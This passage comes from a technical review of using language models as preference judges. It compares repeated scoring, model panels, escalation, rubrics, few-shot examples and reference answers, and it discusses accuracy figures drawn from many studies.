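Lail also added one sentence of criteria to the prompt for each category. For mathematics, the criteria were valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. These raised the full model by 3.0 points with one score. With eight scores, they raised the full model by 2.1 points to 83.6% and mini by 2.3 points to 81.5%, so the gap between the two barely narrowed. Lail didn't try them on nano.

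He fixed the wording before running the experiments, which guards against picking phrases afterwards that happened to score well. But the sentences match the benchmark's known categories. A developer labelling mixed requests would first have to sort them into those categories, and sorting errors could cancel some of a two-point gain.

Another addition to the prompt, which Lail calls calibration, was an already scored answer to a different request, used as a reference point. With one score per answer, it improved the full model by 0.7 to 2.1 points, and a bad reference answer worked slightly better than a good one. With eight scores per answer, the benefit disappeared. Adding a bad reference answer to a prompt that contained the criteria lowered the full model from 83.6% to 82.6% and mini from 81.5% to 79.2%.

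The figures may not transfer to other settings. Lail switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably lowered every score and may have changed the gaps between them. He works for Composo, an evaluation company with a commercial interest in better judges. All three judges came from one model family, so other companies' models may gain more or less from repetition.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

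The scoring rule matters more than any of those. Under Lail's rule, the correct answer must score strictly higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counts as a mistake. Whole-number scores tie often, and averaging several of them makes ties rare because it produces fractional scores such as 8.25 and 8.375. The full model tied on 353 items (20.4%) with one score per answer and on 77 (4.5%) with eight.

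Ai2, the institute that publishes the benchmark, also requires the correct answer to outscore all three others. But in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* dataset, ties earn partial credit equal to the expected score from picking at random among the tied answers, down to a quarter of a point when all four tie. The next table shows the full model's results recalculated with this partial credit, assuming that the correct answer was part of every tie.

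| Answers in each tie | One score | Eight scores | Gain left | Gain due to breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81.9% | 83.7% | 1.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Three | 78.5% | 83.0% | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Four | 76.8% | 82.6% | 5.8 points | 4.0 points |

So breaking ties accounts for between 40 and 80% of the 9.8-point gain. Lail's definition of a tie leaves some doubt about where in that range the share falls. His scoring rule penalises any tie for first place, but he explains the fall in ties by saying that all the averages must be equal, which would describe a four-way tie. If the 353 items are only four-way ties, there were smaller ties as well, and the true share is above 40%. If some of the ties were among wrong answers only, the share is lower.

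The table of scores also fits this explanation. More than half of the full model's gain (5.6 of 9.8 points) came with the second score, which first makes half-points possible. A majority vote would gain nothing from a second vote. Even at temperature zero, where replies barely vary, eight scores beat one by 4.6 points. Neither result is conclusive, because reducing random error would also produce its largest improvement at the second score.

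Despite the 9.8-point improvement, using eight scores instead of one seems to make preference labels less accurate. If the counts cover all ties for first place, a single score produced a clear winner on about 80% of items, and that winner was correct 90% of the time. Eight scores produced a clear winner on 96% of items, and it was correct 85% of the time. The developer gets more labels, but a larger share of them are wrong because the newly decided items are harder to judge. A developer who is willing to discard ties gets more accurate labels from one call.

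Giving partial credit for ties also changes the comparison between small and large judges. GPT-5.4 mini reaches 79.2% with eight scores, 7.5 points above the full model with a single score. With partial credit, the full model's figure would rise to between 77 and 82%, and mini's would rise slightly because it has few ties left. Mini might then lead by several points or not at all.

A cheaper way to break ties is available when the service returns token probabilities. In one of their training methods, Lee and colleagues multiplied each score from 1 to 10 by its probability and added up the results, which gives a fractional score from one call. Unlike Lail's eight replies, this method doesn't average over different explanations.

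### Why averaging lowered accuracy for PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues tried repeated sampling in their summarisation experiment, and it made the judge worse. One rationale at temperature zero gave 78.0% agreement with human labels. For repeated sampling, they sampled 16 written rationales in each order, took the probabilities of the two verdicts after each one, and averaged them. Agreement was then 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and fell steadily to 72.8% at temperature 1.0.

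This result and Lail's can both be true because the comparisons differ. Lail held the temperature at 1.0 and changed the number of scores. Lee and colleagues changed the temperature and the number of rationales together, and they didn't report results for one rationale at a higher temperature. Averaging may have helped in their experiment too, but by less than the higher temperature hurt. They suspected that random sampling produced poorer rationales, and in one example at temperature 1.0 the judge attributed an invented detail to the wrong summary. By contrast, GPT-5.4's accuracy with one score stayed between 71 and 73% at every temperature Lail tried.

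The readout could explain much of the rest. Lee and colleagues started from token probabilities averaged over both orders, so their baseline had almost no ties for extra samples to break. They also found that 4 rationales scored within 0.4 points of 16, so most of the random error between rationales was gone after four, and the judge repeated the errors that remained. Separating the explanations would require comparing one sample with many at the same temperature, with partial credit for ties.

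### Panels of different models

If a judge repeats its own mistakes, a different model might not share them. A panel usually asks several models the same question and takes the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most of his tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using items with a hundred human labels each, but he also tested them on 1,000 preference pairs from the original RewardBench.

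To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the preference pairs φ was 0.44, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which applies the same formula to a larger panel, cautions that the number translates directly into the variance of the average error only when the judges' errors are equally variable.

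The nine-judge panel was right on 92.7% of the preference pairs, while its best single judge was right on 95.5%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 99.5%.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced their shared errors. On the main sentence task, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Rewording the prompt left the correlation unchanged, and asking for reasoning raised it. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy closed almost none of the gap between the panel and one whose judges erred independently. Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

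Kohli's comparison sets a high bar for panels because it measures them against the best single judge, which a developer can identify only with trusted labels. Without those labels, the realistic alternative to a panel is an average judge. Verga and colleagues, who popularised panels of small models in 2024, reported that such panels beat a single large judge. Kohli sees no conflict with his own result, because voting does smooth out the quirks of an average judge. His panel also wasn't made up only of weak models, so his result doesn't rule out that several small judges could beat the best one among them. But Laddha and colleagues' best panel of small judges barely beat its strongest member.

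Judges with different instructions may complement one another better than different models with the same instruction. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave ten judges separate rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. The average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 35.3% for the best single judge. A small network trained to combine the scores explained 57.8%.

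A language model, not people, produced the target ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A broad average may simply suit such a varied group of raters. The measure also penalises a judge whose scores are too high or too low overall, though such an offset doesn't change which answer wins a pair. The learned combination needs labelled training examples, so it goes beyond prompting.

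### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Escalation uses a small judge for most pairs and a stronger one only when the small judge's confidence falls below a threshold. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), the threshold comes with a statistical guarantee of how often the accepted verdicts will agree with people, which a plain majority vote doesn't offer. If the small judge costs a twentieth as much as the strong one and 30% of pairs are escalated, the total cost is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 times the cost of sending every pair to the strong judge.

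The saving is worthwhile only if the cheap judge's uncertainty identifies pairs that it gets wrong and the stronger judge gets right. Lail measured uncertainty by the spread of eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini, which was a weak signal. In the full model, the correlation between spread and correctness was only −0.13. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time has no spread, so its worst errors never reach the stronger model. Where mini's scores varied, the full model's tended to vary too (a correlation of 0.42), so many of the escalated answers were hard for both. Nano's spread was more weakly correlated with the full model's, at 0.11.

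Lail's simplest rule replaced mini's score with the full model's whenever mini's spread was large. This seldom changed which of the four answers won, over a wide range of thresholds. Another rule used mini's spread to decide how many calls to make to the full model, averaging no more than two. It reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost of one full-model score, while mini alone with eight scores reached 79.2% at 1.2 times that cost.

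A weighted blend of the two models' scores reached 83.2% on the items Lail used to tune it but 80.2% on about 343 held-out items. He compares this with the full model's 81.5% on the whole set and concludes that blending doesn't help. The 1.3-point gap is within the sampling error of about two points for so few items, so it doesn't establish that blending hurts accuracy. Blending took eight calls to each model and cost 6.1 times the baseline, with no clear improvement over eight calls to the full model alone, which cost 5.0 times the baseline.

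## Written criteria and rubrics

Written criteria can change the standard a judge model applies, whereas calling the model more times does not. A criterion specifies which qualities count, and a set of criteria can break one hard comparison into several easier checks.

A criterion is useful only if the judge has the knowledge needed to check it. In the candle-wax example, "the method gets the wax out" doesn't help a judge that can't predict what hot water does to wax in cloth. "The answer takes off the hard wax before using any heat" is far easier to check, because its author has already supplied that knowledge and the judge only has to read the steps in order. The value of a rubric therefore depends heavily on its author, and a small judge may not write good rubrics.

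### One added sentence

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts and noticed that it preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In their simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. In a second prompt, they added the condition "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a sentence saying that a good summary is precise and concise.

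They tried both prompts on three sets of summaries, comparing each set with summaries from a single model trained with PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) and sampled at temperature zero.

| Summaries from | Wins, human raters | Wins, simple prompt | Wins, concise prompt | Agreement with humans, simple | Agreement with humans, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 58% | 47% | 54% | 70% | 67% |
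| Model without preference training | 43% | 27% | 32% | 77% | 79% |
| PPO model at temperature 1.0 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 86% | 85% |

The extra words in the concise prompt moved the win rate closer to the human figure for two of the three sets. They also reversed one conclusion, because DPO lost to PPO under the simple prompt but won under the concise prompt and among human judges. But agreement with humans on individual pairs rose for one set and fell for two, by three points at most. Each set had only 122 to 272 human responses, so these changes in agreement may be due to chance.

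A win rate can become more accurate even if the individual verdicts don't, because new mistakes in one direction can offset old mistakes in the other. An accurate win rate is enough for ranking two models, but preference labels need accurate individual verdicts. This experiment gives no evidence that the added criterion made those verdicts more accurate.

### From general criteria to a weighted checklist

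A developer can write a longer list of criteria and use it for every request of a given kind. So far the gains have been modest, at one to three points in experiments by Lee and colleagues, Lail, and Cao and colleagues.

General criteria are vague because they have to suit every request, but a rubric written for a single request can specify what that request needs. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) divides such rubrics into hard rules, which come from the request, and principles, which describe good answers more broadly. In one example, the request is for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric has three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, such as a consistent tone. The judge model that used this rubric rejected an answer that exceeded the limit, while two other judge models preferred that answer. Liu and colleagues had also fine-tuned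 the judge that used the rubric, so the rubric may not be the only reason for the difference.

If every item has a yes-or-no answer, the rubric becomes a checklist and a program can do the adding up. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each item a weight and combine the verdicts into one score per answer:

score = sum of ( weight × verdict ), where the verdict is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't

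The answer with the higher score is preferred. Here is an invented rubric for the candle-wax request, applied to the two answers from earlier.

| Item | Weight | Ice answer | Hot-water answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off the hard wax before using any heat | 4 | Yes | No |
| Removes wax that has soaked into the cloth | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns the reader to check that the cloth can take heat | 1 | No | Yes |
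| Explains what to do about dye from coloured wax | 1 | No | Yes |
| Needs only things found in most homes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Weighted total** | **9** | **7** | **5** |

The ice answer wins 7 to 5. If every item counted equally, the hot-water answer would have won 4 to 3. The weights also determine which mistakes can change the label. If the judge misreads the order of the steps and gives the hot-water answer the first item, its total rises to 9 and the label flips. A single mistake on a one-point item would not change the label.

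A judge can also misinterpret the wording of rubric items. A prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tells the judge to require every part of a compound item but to treat examples following "such as" as optional. *Autorubric* (2026) marks each item as either a desired trait or an error. Without that label, a judge might reward an answer for matching an error item such as "recommends boiling water."

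### Who writes the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a rubric's author matters by giving the same judges rubrics from different sources. Its 1,147 answer pairs came from existing benchmarks and covered chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the finished rubrics had four to six items. The table shows how often each judge matched the human preference label with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human-written one.

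| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

With a human rubric, GPT-4o-mini beat every judge that had no rubric or had written its own, including Gemini 3 Pro. This is the strongest evidence so far that a better prompt can make a small judge outperform a large one. When the large judges also had human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini scored 9 to 12 points below them.

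The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, so two judges scored well below 50% without a rubric. A list of requirements that never mentions length or polish corrects this bias, but it would have less to correct on ordinary pairs. The judges without a rubric also had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the improvement may come simply from working through a list before answering.

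Neither problem affects the comparison between a judge's own rubric and a human one, and every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32, and rounds of revision lowered its score slightly. It scored 64.5% with only two items drawn at random from each human rubric.

Self-written rubrics seem to fail because they contain the wrong requirements. In one case, a user wanted Java code to convert SQL database queries into Mongo queries and "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The model's rubric required a particular software library and assumed full coverage was possible, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything. On safety requests, the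 judges scored 25 to 39% with self-written rubrics, depending on the judge and the method, compared with 89 to 95% with human ones.

Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' rubrics included only 26 to 54% of the items that humans wrote, and 54 to 76% of the models' items matched no human item. Zhang and colleagues count all the unmatched items as hallucinations, which may be too harsh, since annotators can overlook a reasonable item. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compares human checklists with GPT-4o's on another dataset. More than half of the items appeared in both, and the items that only GPT-4o wrote often covered something important that the request left unstated.

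The usual method for self-written rubrics also suggests why small judges struggle with it. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge must sketch what a strong answer would cover, list the likely failures, and turn these into four to seven questions before it sees either answer. A model that couldn't answer the request well will probably produce a poor sketch. GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points from its own rubrics, more than most of the larger judges did, but it started much lower and still finished last.

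### A strong model writes, a small one applies

One compromise is to have a strong model write the rubric once per request and let the small judge apply it. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this with checklists written by GPT-4o. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, judged 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which some wrong answers are designed to fool judges. Each judge gave ten verdicts per pair, five with the answers in each order, and the majority verdict was used.

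Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, but checklists helped small models only slightly. Judges without a checklist explained their reasoning before the verdict, which makes this a fairer baseline than RubricBench's and may be why the gains look so much smaller. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the judges were already considering most of what the checklists said.

Longer checklists, shorter ones, revised ones and ones that spelled out the expected answer each worked best for some judges. The last kind adds knowledge, with items such as whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. These worked best for GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but not for the four smallest judges.

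The same study tested using a checklist only when the judge's ten verdicts differed. On LLMBar, this often beat both always using a checklist and never using one. The differences were statistically significant in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. None were significant when judges scored single answers.

In one OpenRubrics test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also an inexpensive model, applied them. Average accuracy over ten test sets was 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for direct judging. Most of that gain came from two categories of RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise formatting instructions and from 63.4% to 79.6% on relevance to the question. The average gain over the other eight sets was 2.3 points. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and fell by ten points on the easier chat questions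 from the original RewardBench.

Across these results, rubrics help most when a request contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook, and much less when both answers meet the requirements and people simply prefer one. Liu and colleagues also had the open Qwen3-8B write and apply its own rubrics, and it scored 57.7% on the same ten sets. They don't report its score without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the rubrics helped.

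The cost depends on how often the developer can reuse each rubric. Suppose one call to the small judge costs a twentieth as much as one to the strong model, and having the strong model write a rubric costs as much as having it give one verdict. If each request has only one pair to judge, a rubric plus one small-judge call would cost 1.05 times as much as asking the strong model for the verdict, and the label would be less reliable.

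Rubrics are more efficient when each request has four answers. Scoring all four with the strong model takes four units. Writing one rubric and scoring each answer against it with the small judge takes 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, or 30% as much. If the developer later samples four new answers to the same request, scoring them with the existing rubric takes only 0.2 units. Human-written rubrics need even more reuse to be worthwhile, because each one in RubricBench took the work of three people, any of whom could have labelled a pair directly in less time.

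### One call per criterion or one call for all

The small judge can check all the items in a single call or make a separate call for each. With five items and two answers, separate checks take ten calls instead of one or two.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole list in one call. In each of the benchmark's 3,486 items, a judge decides whether an answer meets one criterion. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. On a sample of these items, Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% with separate calls and 69.9% with a single call, while GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% and 70.4%. The cheaper Qwen with separate calls therefore beat GPT-4.1 with a single call.

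The benchmark's construction probably exaggerates this advantage. Pan and colleagues had four strong models check whole lists in one pass and discarded every criterion on which they agreed. The models then re-examined the disputed criteria one at a time, and these verdicts became the reference labels, with arbitration where needed. The benchmark therefore favors criteria that are hard to judge in a single pass, and its labels come mostly from judging them one at a time. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160.

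Even a single check can be hard for a small model. On the easier part of the benchmark, with one criterion per call, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2%. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Xie and colleagues also found that written verdicts on single criteria improved steeply between the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges they tried. Splitting a comparison into criteria therefore helps only if the judge can assess the individual criteria. A program can check some of them instead, such as word limits and required formats, and judges in RubricEval found formatting criteria relatively hard.

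In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University studied how the other rules in a list affect a judge's reading of one rule. They used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Six judges, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Haiku 5.5, checked every exchange against each rule alone and against the full set.

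The judges were more lenient with a rule when the prompt also contained other rules. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards finding fewer violations. In an example from Liao and colleagues' summary of the work, an AI model tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violations when the prompt contained the full set.

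Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on an exchange if its verdict on a whole set of rules conflicts with its verdicts on the individual rules. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Some of that rise comes from running more checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44% of exchanges. With two rules, the figure is 2%. The study has no human verdicts to establish which reading of a rule is right, and many of the largest shifts involved style, such as being warm or creative, where a judge looking at one rule may well be too strict. However, the shift also affected rules that OpenAI ranks among its most important, including one on preventing imminent harm.

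Asking judges to be more systematic did not reliably make them more consistent. Liao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged the judge to go through every rule and one that required a written verdict on each. The strictest prompt made three judges more consistent and two less so. The final verdicts almost always followed from the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same reply, so the judges were combining them correctly. The inconsistency came from how they read each rule when the others were present.

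Further training worked better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the separate checks cut Gemma 4 31B's inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new exchanges. Clarifying the rules also helped, without changing the judge. An automated procedure rewrote the rules to remove ambiguity, and the two best versions stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges consistent but made about 4% inconsistent.

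These findings apply only loosely to preference labels. Every judge with a published size has at least 30 billion parameters, and a rubric for one request usually has around five items rather than 57. Leniency also does less harm in a comparison, because excusing the same fault in both answers doesn't change the difference between their scores. It does harm when only one answer has the fault, because the item that should have separated the two answers no longer does.

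A single call carries another risk if the judge also picks the winner, because it may not follow the rubric when choosing. Even with human rubrics, judges in RubricBench sometimes marked an answer as failing an essential requirement and then chose it for its better explanation. Others counted the items met without considering their importance, or broke a tie with a standard that wasn't in the rubric. Having the judge return only the item verdicts and letting a program apply the weights prevents all three mistakes without adding model calls. This can't correct a wrong item verdict, but separate calls may help with that.

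A small judge can check each item in a separate call and still use fewer units than the strong model. In the earlier example with four answers, checking five items separately takes 20 small-judge calls, or one unit, which brings the total with the rubric to 2.0 units, against 4 for the strong model. Checking the whole list in one call per answer and then repeating only the heavily weighted items separately takes fewer calls. In the wax example, that would mean one extra call per answer for the item about heat, the only one where a single mistake reverses the label.

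## Worked examples and reference answers in the prompt

Besides a rubric, which describes the standard in words, a developer can add few-shot examples or a reference answer to the prompt. A few-shot example shows the judge how someone decided another case. For the candle-wax request, it might contain a question about getting ink out of a shirt, two answers, and the verdict that the first is better. A reference answer responds to the request itself, so here it would be a sound method for getting wax out of a tablecloth.

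If a small judge lacks knowledge of what hot water does to wax in cloth, the ink example won't supply it. The reference answer will, and the judge then only has to identify which answer follows similar steps. If the judge has that knowledge but tends to pick longer answers than the developer wants, a few examples in which the shorter answer wins may be more useful.

### What examples can fix

Examples can show the judge the output format. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested an early small open model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Depending on the prompt, 22.5 to 78.8% of its replies were errors, often because it wrote a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B" instead of following the template. A program can't easily turn such replies into labels.

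Examples can also show a judge how people use a rating scale. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) added one human-judged example for each possible label. When Claude 3 Sonnet rated the fluency of summaries, its agreement with people rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The low initial agreement suggests that the model could recognise fluent text but used the scale differently from the human raters. But in most of the tests the examples barely helped, and the average performance of Llama-3 70B fell by 1.4%. A judge that picks one of two answers has no scale to misread, so it has less to gain from such examples.

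A third use of worked examples is to show the model an unusual standard. If a company wants support replies that sound warm but never apologise twice, three judged pairs may convey that better than a paragraph of instructions.

### The first tests, on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Zheng and colleagues tested whether examples reduce position bias. They generated two answers to each of 80 questions by calling GPT-3.5 twice, so the answers were very similar. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, first without examples and then with three: one in which A was better, one in which B was better, and one tie.

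| Judge | Consistent in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1, no examples | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1, three examples | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

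With examples in the prompt, all three judges became more consistent, but GPT-3.5 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. GPT-4's agreement with human votes stayed about the same. The example of a tie may explain part of the gain in consistency. A judge that calls a pair a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and it could easily learn to do this when the answers are nearly identical. Zheng and colleagues went back to the prompt without examples for their main experiments, partly because longer prompts made each call more expensive. In Lee and colleagues' experiments from the same year, adding eight examples made the judge less accurate.

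### How examples mislead a judge

A model can copy superficial features of the examples instead of applying the standard they illustrate. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) describes two such biases, which Zhao and colleagues identified in 2021. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common label among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat the label nearest the end of the prompt. If four of five examples end in "A", a judge may favour A regardless of what the answers say. This looks just like position bias, so judging each pair in both orders will expose it. The developer can prevent much of it by using equal numbers of A and B verdicts in a mixed order.

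*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) finds that an unbalanced set of examples can inflate judges' verdicts but doesn't correspondingly deflate them, because the effect interacts with the leniency that judges already have. It cites earlier research in which the mix of labels affected a model's output more than whether the labels were correct, and in which reordering the examples shifted results by up to 30 points. If that holds for judges, carefully chosen examples may teach the model little more than how often to give each answer.

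Judges can also learn biases from the examples that swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove. If the longer answer wins in every example, the judge may learn to prefer longer answers, whichever comes first. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies how models pick up this preference from their prompts. Scoring examples carry a similar risk, since a single answer marked 7 may pull later scores towards 7.

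Small models are probably more susceptible to these problems. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a sentiment test with four examples per prompt, in every possible unbalanced mix of positive and negative. The majority label had less influence on larger models and on models trained to follow instructions. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) reports that, in another classification task, examples largely stopped three models from answering "no" to everything. Two of them then reached 84 to 86% accuracy, but Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" too often, much as GPT-3.5 had switched from one position to the other.

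Examples that contain only a verdict may also lead a model to reason less. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, found that five examples with answers but no reasoning lowered the accuracy of every open model tested. The drop was largest for models that otherwise reasoned the most. Diagnosis is a different task from preference judging, but examples that give only "A" or "B" could likewise lead a judge to skip its reasoning.

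Long lists of examples are also a problem because they make the request being judged a small part of the prompt. Research cited in *AMEL* (2026) found that models use material in the middle of a long context less well than material at either end.

### More examples, and closer ones

Tests on newer small models mostly show small effects. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with 20. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.412 to 0.443, GPT-5 nano's from 0.487 to 0.515, and the larger GPT-4o's from 0.483 to 0.523. GPT-4o gained the most, so the examples didn't help the small models catch up.

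*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how often judges preferred their own answers to another model's. Adding examples to the prompt changed that rate by at most four percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by less than two for Qwen2.5-7B. The rates don't show how many individual verdicts changed, or whether the verdicts were correct with or without examples.

Adding examples beyond the first few seems to make little difference. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. Results usually changed little beyond three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

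Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*. GPT-4o scored answers to school mathematics problems twice. Adding examples made its two scores match more often when the examples included a written evaluation, but had almost no effect when they contained only questions and answers. A model had written those evaluations, so GPT-4o may have learned to imitate that model's scoring habits without becoming more accurate. The researchers also had GPT-4o assess the quality of the resulting evaluations, but this can't rule out imitation. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest and offers limited guidance on small judges.

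Choosing examples that resemble the case being judged is more promising. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) showed judges how people had annotated other answers to the same request. The judges decided whether an answer leaked private information or left out something the user needed. On 60 answers with carefully checked labels, average kappa for leaks rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.54 with some and 0.59 with more. For omissions, it rose from 0.29 to 0.37 and then 0.47.

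Those gains are much larger than the others, probably because the annotations give the judge information about the request as well as a standard. If a person has already marked one answer down for revealing a patient's diagnosis, the judge can check the next one for the same fault. A reference answer helps in much the same way. The judges in this test ran at high reasoning effort, so a small model that answers immediately may gain less.

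### What a reference answer adds

To judge a mathematics answer, a model must work out the right result and check whether the answer reaches it. A reference answer in the prompt removes the first step. Even a judge that could solve the problem unaided may need this help. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes repeated the mistakes in wrong solutions they showed it. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call and put that solution in the judge prompt, wrong verdicts fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

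However, a model can't supply knowledge it lacks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of 40 mathematics and reasoning references GPT-4 had written for the benchmark MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. The researchers corrected the faulty references by hand and added 160 business and finance questions with references written by experts.

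Six models answered all 200 questions, and finance analysts marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. Each judge graded single answers as correct or incorrect and compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The prompt included either no reference answer, one written by the judge, or the human-written one. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the analysts' labels.

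| Judge | Single, none | Single, own | Single, human | Pairs, none | Pairs, own | Pairs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

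On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with a human reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with a reference it wrote itself. Krumdick and colleagues make this their headline result, and it is striking because Qwen could answer fewer than half of the finance questions itself. The gap between the two judges was 0.23 without references and 0.05 when both had human references.

Preference labels come from comparing pairs of answers, though, and the result is weaker there. Qwen with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.56, below the 0.64 for GPT-4o with a reference it wrote itself. On F1, the two were about level at 0.85 and 0.86. When both judges had human references, GPT-4o's lead in kappa was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 without any. Part of Qwen's trouble may be position bias, since a reference doesn't necessarily stop a judge from favouring whichever answer comes first. If a judge's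 verdict changed with the order, Krumdick and colleagues recorded a tie, which could never be right on these pairs.

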